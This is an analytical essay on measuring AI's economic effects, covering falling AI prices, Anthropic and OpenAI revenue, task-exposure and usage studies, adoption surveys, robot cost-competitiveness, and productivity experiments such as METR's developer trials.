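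The main example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall based on the unrounded costs.

Rates of decline varied widely around this average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The cost of achieving a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when models had just reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark barely changed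 for a long time before dropping sharply in mid-2026.

Other methods give very different rates. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. The lowest estimates come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores.

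Zhu calculated the price change from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways. The matched-model method, which tracks each model's own price per token and ignores differences between models, gave a fall of 7% a year. The hedonic method, which statisticians also use for computers, estimates how price depends on capability and then calculates the price change for a fixed level of capability. It gave a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly over the period, so this 40% fall came entirely from companies selling better models at similar prices.

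The methods disagree because they treat new models differently. Suppose one model stays at $10 per million tokens and a rival launches an equally capable model at $2. The matched-model method records no change, because no existing price has moved. A method that tracks the price of the cheapest adequate model records a fall of 80%. The hedonic method gives a figure in between, because both models are still on sale.

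| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's list price per token | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | List price per token at constant capability, averaged over models on sale | 40% |
| OECD index that Zhu cites | Quality-adjusted prices in 2023 and 2024, including other kinds of AI model | 58% |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of reaching a given benchmark performance | 80% to 90% |
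| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 92% |

The studies also use different units. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of answering a question, which also falls if a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu looked at the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen after adjusting for quality. But the data for that test included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so the result doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

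Zhu's hedonic estimate is uncertain because it depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. Removing six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it cut the estimated price fall from 40% to 29% a year, or from 59% to 32% with another statistical treatment. This illustrates the problem Lewis raised, that benchmarks may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are.

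Epoch's figure suits a buyer who can easily switch to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu's hedonic index is better for describing list prices across the whole market. Neither measures how much cheaper a piece of work becomes. Suppose an AI attempt at a task costs $5 and checking it takes $20 of a worker's time. A 13-fold price fall cuts the cost of the attempt to 38 cents, but it cuts the total cost by only 18%, from $25 to $20.38. Cheaper AI matters more for tasks that need little checking, or where the price of AI was previously the main obstacle.

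### The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed revenue figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 2 November as part of its plan to list its shares. OpenAI, which had not yet listed its shares, gave investors some figures later that month, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026) compares the two companies in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

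| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 12 times as high | Almost 3 times as high |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The two revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, the first method records $100 and the second records $80.

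Companies also often quote annualised revenue, which extends a recent sales pace to a full year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue works out to $40 billion a year, but the company told investors that it had ended September at an annualised $50 billion. Both figures can be correct if sales grew quickly during the quarter. The annualised figure then stayed at about $50 billion through the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A single annualised figure is therefore a poor guide to the next year's sales.

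Revenue is good evidence that people and firms currently find AI worth paying for. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers had each brought Anthropic over $1 million in the preceding twelve months. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total. Such growth is hard to explain by small trials alone, but it does not show that the benefits to customers exceeded their spending.

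### What revenue can hide

Falling prices can make revenue and use move in opposite directions. If the price falls 13-fold and use rises 5-fold, revenue falls by about 62%, to 5/13 of what it was. In practice, use has grown fast enough to outweigh the price cuts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, the same use would have increased revenue by 52% instead of 47%.

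Economists adjust revenue for price changes to estimate how much a company has sold, and the result can depend heavily on which price index they use. Anthropic's revenue rose 12.3-fold in a year. If prices fell by 7% over that year, it sold 13 times as much AI. If they fell by 40%, it sold 20 times as much, and if they fell 13-fold, about 160 times as much. These price declines come from indexes that don't cover Anthropic's own sales, so the calculation is only an illustration. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, without hedonic adjustment, for software in its consumer price index. Applying that method to AI would give a result near the lowest of the three estimates.

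Customers may also be paying less than the service costs. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. That spending includes research, training new models and serving people who pay nothing, so OpenAI may not be losing money on each paying customer. But investors are covering the difference, and some customers might leave if prices had to cover all the costs. This is less of a concern for Anthropic's revenue, because its operating loss was $567 million and it made a profit excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

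Adding up the revenue of several AI companies overstates what final customers spend. Suppose a user pays $100 for an AI app, the app's maker pays Anthropic $60 for access to a model, and Anthropic pays a cloud company $40 for computing. The three companies together report $200 of revenue from $100 of final spending. GDP avoids this by counting only the value each company adds, here $40, $20 and $40. Some companies also sell to each other. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an article in The Register, which points out that much of Anthropic's computing power relies on customers that are also its competitors.

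Some AI revenue replaces other spending. If a firm cancels a $1 million software contract and buys $1 million of AI services instead, AI revenue rises but the firm's total spending does not. The firm presumably prefers the new service, but its gain is the difference in value between the two products, which could be much less than $1 million.

These problems limit what researchers can learn about productivity from revenue. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output, while AI's effect on national productivity still appears small. So revenue can grow fast while measured productivity gains little. But this comparison doesn't test whether revenue predicts productivity, because the gains could come years after the spending, as they did with computers. A company's total revenue also isn't detailed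 enough to test this. Researchers would need to know which industries or firms bought the AI, and whether their output per hour later grew faster than that of similar buyers who spent less.

### The benefits users don't pay for

Most ChatGPT users probably pay nothing. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, reports that OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every twelve users. Revenue therefore excludes much of the benefit to consumers.

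The price a subscriber pays is only a lower limit on the benefit they receive. Suppose a user pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would have to be paid $100 to give it up for a month. The user gains a consumer surplus of $80, which isn't counted in the company's revenue. If the chatbot were free, the surplus would be $100 and the revenue would be zero.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. In online experiments, they asked users how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average was $98. Multiplying that by twelve months and about 82 million users gives roughly that total, which is about a third of one per cent of US GDP.

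The estimate depends heavily on the average answer, which a few high valuations can raise. People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so asking what they would pay could produce a much lower total. On the other hand, the figure covers only one country in 2024, when far fewer people used AI. It also measures welfare rather than productivity. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot in the evening may value it highly without producing more at work.

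## Records of use and estimates of exposed tasks

Revenue shows how much customers spend on AI, but not what work they use it for. Exposure studies estimate which tasks AI could do or speed up, and usage studies classify what people have asked it to do. Surveys of workers and firms measure how many of them use AI.

### How researchers rate exposure

Most exposure studies rely on O*NET, the US Department of Labor database that EconEvals also uses. It lists the tasks in each occupation. Wan and colleagues count 18,796 tasks in total. Software developers have 17, including analysing what users need and fixing errors in existing programs.

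Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published the most influential exposure study, *GPTs are GPTs*, in 2023. They asked experts on language models, and separately GPT-4, whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes. The raters classed each task as directly exposed, exposed only with extra software built around the model, or not exposed. The researchers then turned each set of ratings into three scores, which give different weights to tasks that need extra software, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

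Suppose an occupation has ten tasks. Three are directly exposed, four are exposed only with extra software and three are not exposed. The occupation scores 30% if the software-dependent tasks don't count, 50% if they count half and 70% if they count fully. So two people can agree about every task and still quote figures 40 percentage points apart. The score also depends on the threshold for time saved, because a task that AI makes 40% quicker counts as unexposed.

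The study's most quoted estimate is that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, which is a low threshold. *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap*, from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, notes that the International Monetary Fund and the European Parliament have both cited the study. It warns that the limitations of such scores compound, because researchers rate one model against an American list of jobs split into separate tasks.

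In 2026 BLS combined five measures of AI exposure to sort 831 occupations into four categories, from low to very high. Three of the measures are theoretical and based on AI capabilities no later than mid-2023. The other two come from usage records for Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS converted every score to a rank among occupations before combining them. If AI became able to do twice as much in every occupation, the ranks would stay the same, so these categories can't show how fast AI is progressing.

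### Why exposure implies neither productivity gains nor job losses

BLS warns that its categories are not forecasts of productivity, employment, wages or adoption. All five measures treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, so they do not account for bottlenecks that can keep output from rising when one task gets faster.

The effect of even a large productivity gain on jobs depends partly on demand. Suppose AI doubles a web agency's productivity by halving the hours it needs to build a website. If lower prices bring in 50% more orders, the agency needs 25% fewer hours of work than before. If orders triple, it needs 50% more.

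TechInformed points out that BLS expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% by 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%, although both occupations have very high exposure to AI.

### How Anthropic classifies conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Claude matches a sample of conversations to O*NET tasks, using a system designed to protect users' privacy. It also labels each conversation as automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input, such as asking for a translation, or for an edited email and then a more casual version. In augmentation, the user and Claude work together, such as by refining a draft, checking work or explaining a subject.

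Revising an email is hard to distinguish from refining a draft. The labels "automation" and "augmentation" also describe conversations rather than jobs, so a conversation with either label may or may not lead to job losses.

The automation share depends heavily on how people reach Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic found automation in 77% of business use through its API, which lets companies' software call Claude directly, and in about half of conversations on the Claude.ai website. The trade publication PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 52% of website conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. It attributes a sharp fall in API automation over the same period to a change in how workflows are classified. A trend in the automation share may therefore reflect a change in classification rather than in use.

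The newest edition, which Anthropic published in June 2026, samples conversations continuously instead of one week at a time. It also records what each conversation produces. In Claude's chat and its office agent, Cowork, the most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, but that figure excludes Claude Code. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

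People also delegate more in some products than in others. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions more often use the most capable models, but a gap in autonomy remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model. If users move from chat to Claude Code, overall automation can rise even if the models don't improve.

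The June edition also shows why the number of tokens is a poor measure of value. On average, conversations about better-paid work use more tokens. Tasks typical of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, use roughly 2.5 times as many as tasks typical of editors, who earn $37. But pharmacists' typical tasks use only about a twentieth as many as those of statistical assistants, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

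### How ChatGPT use compares

In OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Writing was the most common use at work. About 4% of all messages concerned programming, whereas tasks from computing and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of Claude use.

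Part of this difference is real, since Claude is popular with programmers, but part comes from how the studies were done. The OpenAI study counted messages rather than conversations, ended a year before Anthropic's newest edition, and left out business accounts and the API, where much of the programming takes place.

The two companies also divide conversations differently. OpenAI's researchers separated "asking" for information or advice (49% of messages) from "doing", where the user wants a finished output (40%), and put the rest under "expressing". OpenAI counts a request to draft an email as "doing", but Anthropic could label it automation or augmentation, depending on how the conversation continues. Comparing the companies' automation rates would therefore require reclassifying both sets of conversations by the same rules.

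### What one company's logs cannot show

Anthropic can tell what task a conversation resembles but usually not who is doing it. A shopkeeper who asks for help with a lease is recorded as doing a lawyer's task. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of use. Managers made up 23% of these respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other tasks. The survey has its own selection effects. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment.

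The logs cover only part of the work that AI could do. In the January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), ten tasks accounted for 24% of conversations. Wan and colleagues note that this edition gave figures for only 17.2% of O*NET tasks, because it left out tasks with too few conversations or accounts. A task may be missing because nobody uses AI for it, because people use a rival's model for it, or because it is rare. Anthropic's logs also show growth when a firm switches from ChatGPT to Claude, even if the firm uses no more AI than before.

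Logs also cover only the conversation. They don't record whether the user relied on the answer, how long checking it took, how long the task would have taken without AI, or changes in how a firm is organised. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

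The most frequent use of AI may not be the most important one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions, more than its estimated 27.6% share of researchers' time. But scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance for results. A rise in data-analysis sessions would therefore be weak evidence that science was moving faster.

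### Why adoption surveys disagree

Surveys can cover users of every AI product, as well as people who use none, but their estimates of AI use in the United States around the end of 2025 ranged from 12% to 78%.

| What the survey counted | Source of the data | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI daily in the previous week | Real-Time Population Survey | 12% |
| Firms that used AI | Census Bureau survey | 18% |
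| The same firms, weighted by employment | Census Bureau survey | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work at all | Real-Time Population Survey | 41% |
| Labour force at firms that used language models | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 54% |
| Labour force at firms that used any AI | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% |

The second weighted figure for firms in the Census data comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The other figures are from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares the three surveys.

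The measured rate of AI adoption depends on whether firms or workers are counted, and on how firms are weighted. In a hypothetical economy with ten firms and 1,000 workers, nine firms have ten workers each and don't use AI. The tenth has 910 workers, of whom 300 use it. The adoption rate is 10% of firms, 30% of workers, or 91% if each firm is weighted by its number of workers. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms, though less so. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and employ about 27% of workers, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%.

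Allen thinks that differences in sampling and units explain most of the variation. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. How the question is worded and who answers it probably matter a great deal too. The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and in November 2025 changed this to "any of its business functions". Reported adoption in manufacturing then jumped from about 5% to 12%. The 78% comes from executives, who may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

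The Census figures also seem too low to describe all use at work. They put only 32% of employees at firms that use AI, yet 41% of workers say they use it. The surveys cover slightly different groups, but some firms must be failing to report light use, or use that managers don't know about. The Census survey is therefore better for tracking firms' deliberate adoption, and the worker survey is better for estimating how many people use AI in their jobs.

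Both have since risen modestly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI adoption at 17% to 20% of firms between December 2025 and May 2026, with 20% to 23% expecting to use AI within six months. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs and 62% of adults aged 18 to 64 used it for any purpose, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

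### Users and hours of use

A count of weekly users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question and to a programmer who runs several agents all day. According to Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. The average of about 26 messages per user doesn't show how many people were heavy users or what users gained.

In November 2025, 35% of US workers had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, almost three times the share who had used it daily. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the largest group of executives, 35%, reported using AI for up to one hour a week, and another 29% reported using it for between one and five hours. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes adoption at US firms as widespread but shallow.

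If a worker uses AI for one hour of a 40-hour week and works twice as fast during that hour, they complete what would have been 41 hours of work, a gain of 2.5%. With ten hours of use, the gain would be 25%. Statistics on weekly users would count the worker once in either case, so the hours of AI use nationally could grow tenfold with no change in the number of users. Surveys that ask about hours and tasks are more useful for predicting productivity, though people may not remember their hours accurately.

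### Robots that can do the work but cost too much

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) shows how far capability can exceed impact. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, and rates which job tasks they can perform today. Robots can do about three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which take up 34% of all working hours. But they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

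Most of the three quarters of physical tasks rated as feasible for robots are feasible only in limited settings. The study distinguishes places designed for robots, such as assembly lines, from fairly orderly ones, such as warehouses, and unpredictable ones, such as roads (최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*). A robot that can pack boxes only on a purpose-built line still counts as able to do the task, though most packers may work elsewhere.

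Most of the rest would cost too much to automate. 최 gives the example of welding. A robot with a camera and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating this work as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Rating welding as a separate task leaves out the cost of the other work.

The study estimates that robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks if prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year. At that rate, robots would be about 70% cheaper after 40 years. If prices fell by 10% a year instead, the same reduction would take less than 12 years. The forecast depends heavily on the past trend continuing. Regulation or customers' preferences could also slow adoption even after robots became cheap.

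Over the past 50 years, however, wages and employment declined more in occupations with higher exposure to robots. This doesn't establish that robots caused the declines, since many of the same occupations also faced foreign competition and simpler kinds of machinery. But it is a reason not to dismiss exposure just because its effects are small today.

### What exposure scores have predicted

The 2023 ratings of tasks' exposure to language models predicted fairly well which kinds of work people would use AI for. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic (2026) found that tasks rated fully exposed accounted for 68% of Claude use and tasks rated unexposed for only 3%. The ratings predate nearly all of this use, so they count as a forecast.

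The St. Louis Fed tested the exposure scores against a survey of workers rather than one company's logs. It asked nearly 14,000 people, in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed and which of those they used AI for. Some scores explained about half of the variation in AI use between occupations and between tasks.

Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, compared with a predicted 61%, probably because they handle sensitive records. Common exposure scores underestimated use in some jobs that combine manual or face-to-face work with planning and looking things up. Computer and office machine repairers (75.7%), special education teachers (70.9%) and laundry workers (49.0%) used AI at about twice the predicted rate. Exposure scores were also poor at predicting whether a particular person used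 AI. Experience was a better predictor, since people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks.

The scores are much less informative about how much use to expect. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found that Claude use covered 33%. The 33% would be higher if it included use of other companies' models. Wan and colleagues also found little Claude use for most exposed tasks.

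Evidence that exposure predicts changes in jobs is weaker. Anthropic combined theoretical exposure with records of Claude use into a measure it calls observed exposure, giving more weight to automated work. BLS expects occupations that score higher on this measure to grow more slowly through 2034, according to thetimes.gr (2026). BestHub's *Anthropic’s AI Labor Impact Report Reveals Surprising Employment Gaps* reports that the correlation disappears with theoretical exposure alone. But agreement with a forecast is not evidence about actual employment. The main sign of an effect on actual employment so far is slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports.

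BLS published its 2026 categories before most of the period its projections cover, so researchers will be able to test them properly against employment and wages in later years. They would need to use the original version of the categories and account for trends that began before AI.

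## Productivity experiments and self-reports

Usage records show what people ask AI to do, but not how long the work would have taken without it. An experiment can measure this by giving AI to some workers, or allowing it for some tasks, and comparing the results with the rest. If researchers assign access at random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Surveys are cheaper and cover more kinds of work, but they ask people to estimate how they would have done without AI, which few of them have tested.

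### Early results from customer support and writing

The best-known early results come from models that are now several generations old. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more, and those with two months on the job did as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant. The most skilled gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The company introduced the tool in stages rather than at random, so the result depends on the assumption that productivity would otherwise have followed the same trend for agents who got it early and those who got it late.

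In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Noy told MIT Economics, in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, that the gains are smaller in real work, where people have to check facts and write prompts.

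The two figures use different units. A worker who needs 40% less time per task can do 67% more tasks per hour (1 / 0.6 = 1.67), and an agent who resolves 15% more issues per hour spends 13% less time on each. In either unit, the gap between the studies is wider than the gap between 40 and 15. Differences between the models probably explain part of it. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, dates the support assistant's model to 2020 or 2021 and estimates that its training used about a tenth of the compute used for the ChatGPT model.

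### METR's trial with experienced developers

In early 2025 METR ran a trial that gave a very different result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was available, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with AI features.

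Listing the tasks in advance avoids a weakness of many software studies, which count lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can raise all three without more work getting done, for instance if it writes longer code or developers split one change into several.

After adjusting for task difficulty, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

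Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though their time forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6).

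Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. The sample was too small to test each explanation properly.

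These conditions limit how far the result applies. Becker and colleagues say AI could still help a lot with new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools also became outdated quickly. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that still citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

### The follow-up and the tasks developers held back

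METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
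| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The more serious problem, in METR's view, was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without it.

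Suppose developers have 100 tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 10% on 50 of them and by 60% on the other 50, so the average saving is 35%. Now suppose they hold back 25 of the tasks with the larger saving. The trial then measures

(50 × 10% + 25 × 60%) / 75 = 27%.

| High-gain tasks held back | Average saving the trial measures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 25 | 27% |
| 40 | 18% |
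| 50 | 10% |

This is a selection effect, and randomisation does not remove it. Random assignment allows a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit, but gives no information about the tasks they don't submit. A larger trial would measure the 27% more precisely but would not remove the selection effect either.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI helped. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt their judgement, but they could overestimate every gain and still rank the tasks roughly correctly. The developer in the first trial who warned against citing it later also withheld important or daunting tasks, so that trial may have had a milder form of the same problem.

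Agents also make it hard to define how long a task takes. Suppose an agent runs for an hour, and the developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking it and the rest on other work. The task could be recorded as taking either an hour or ten minutes. Some participants told METR that this made it hard to report their time.

METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It has considered several redesigns. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade developers to submit all their tasks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which to submit, but the tasks would be less like their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the incentive to withhold individual tasks, but it would drive away more of the people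 who rely on AI and require more participants to detect an effect.

### Newer evidence from workplaces

Other researchers have used the records that software keeps automatically. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when many began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI. It used the output of engineers who adopted neither tool to predict what the adopters would have produced without them. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Repeating the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 showed no effect, as it should have. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those.

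Engineers still chose whether to adopt an agent, and a team about to release a product might have both adopted one and merged more code. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools. They say a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

When developers code faster, they may create extra work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI, which tracks the work of 22,000 developers. The paper reports that individual gains had persisted until May 2026, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. The overall effect may still have been positive, since even when a rare problem triples, the harm can be smaller than the benefit of a modest gain in output. But a count of pull requests wouldn't reveal these problems.

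Office work outside programming shows smaller effects. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Those who used Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook and Teams spent half an hour less each week reading email (1.25% of a 40-hour week) and finished documents 12% faster. Time in meetings fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many. The experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024, and workers in either group could also use tools such as ChatGPT, according to a companion paper, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). The comparison therefore measures the benefit of this assistant over whatever else people were using, which may be less than the benefit of AI over no AI.

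An experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba shows why access and use need separate estimates. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents. In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% (about three seconds) and the length of the whole chat, which was nearly eight minutes, by 1.1% (about five seconds).

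On an average day, agents with access used a suggestion in only 28.7% of their chats. If the assistant helps only when agents use it, dividing the effect of access by that share gives the effect of use:

7.9% / 0.287 = 27.5%.

Ni and colleagues' full calculation gives 27.6%, which is the figure an engineer needs to judge how good the suggestions are. An executive who wants to know what buying the tool achieved needs the 7.9%, which can rise if agents use the tool more, even if the model doesn't improve.

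Customers also rated the service slightly higher, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the fifth of agents with the best ratings beforehand, ratings fell and more customers came back. A firm that tracked only speed and average ratings would have missed this. Like the customer-support study in the United States, the experiment suggests that AI helps weaker workers most, although here the best workers did noticeably worse with it.

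### Does more compute make people faster?

Most experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, compared people who had different models, which directly tests whether training compute predicts productivity. In the 2024 experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, each working either without AI or with one of 13 models. Tasks took an average of ten minutes without AI and just under seven with a model.

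For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators took 12.3% less time, and their work improved by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Their earnings per minute, which included bonuses for high quality, rose by 16.1%. The time saving was 21.1% for translators who had been slow on a first task without AI and 4.9% for those who had been fast.

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes and included revising a financial report and analysing the results of a business experiment.

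| | Translators, 2024 | Consultants, analysts and managers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per tenfold increase in compute | −12.3% (p = 0.001) | −6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Change in time per year of model progress | Not reported | −8% (p ≈ 0.04) |
| Change in quality per tenfold increase in compute | +0.25 points out of 7 | None detectable |

A p-value of 0.31 means that if compute had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large 31% of the time. The second experiment therefore supports the claim that newer models make people faster, but it provides little evidence that compute is the reason. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but this split depends on the uncertain 6%. Larger models also tend to be newer, so the translators' 12.3% may include some of the benefit of better algorithms.

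More surprisingly, people using AI for the analytical tasks averaged about 4.3 out of 7 for quality whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI. When Merali had the models do these tasks alone, the grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse. They had no financial reason to make the work worse, because any grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, and submitting the best models' work unchanged would usually have earned the bonus.

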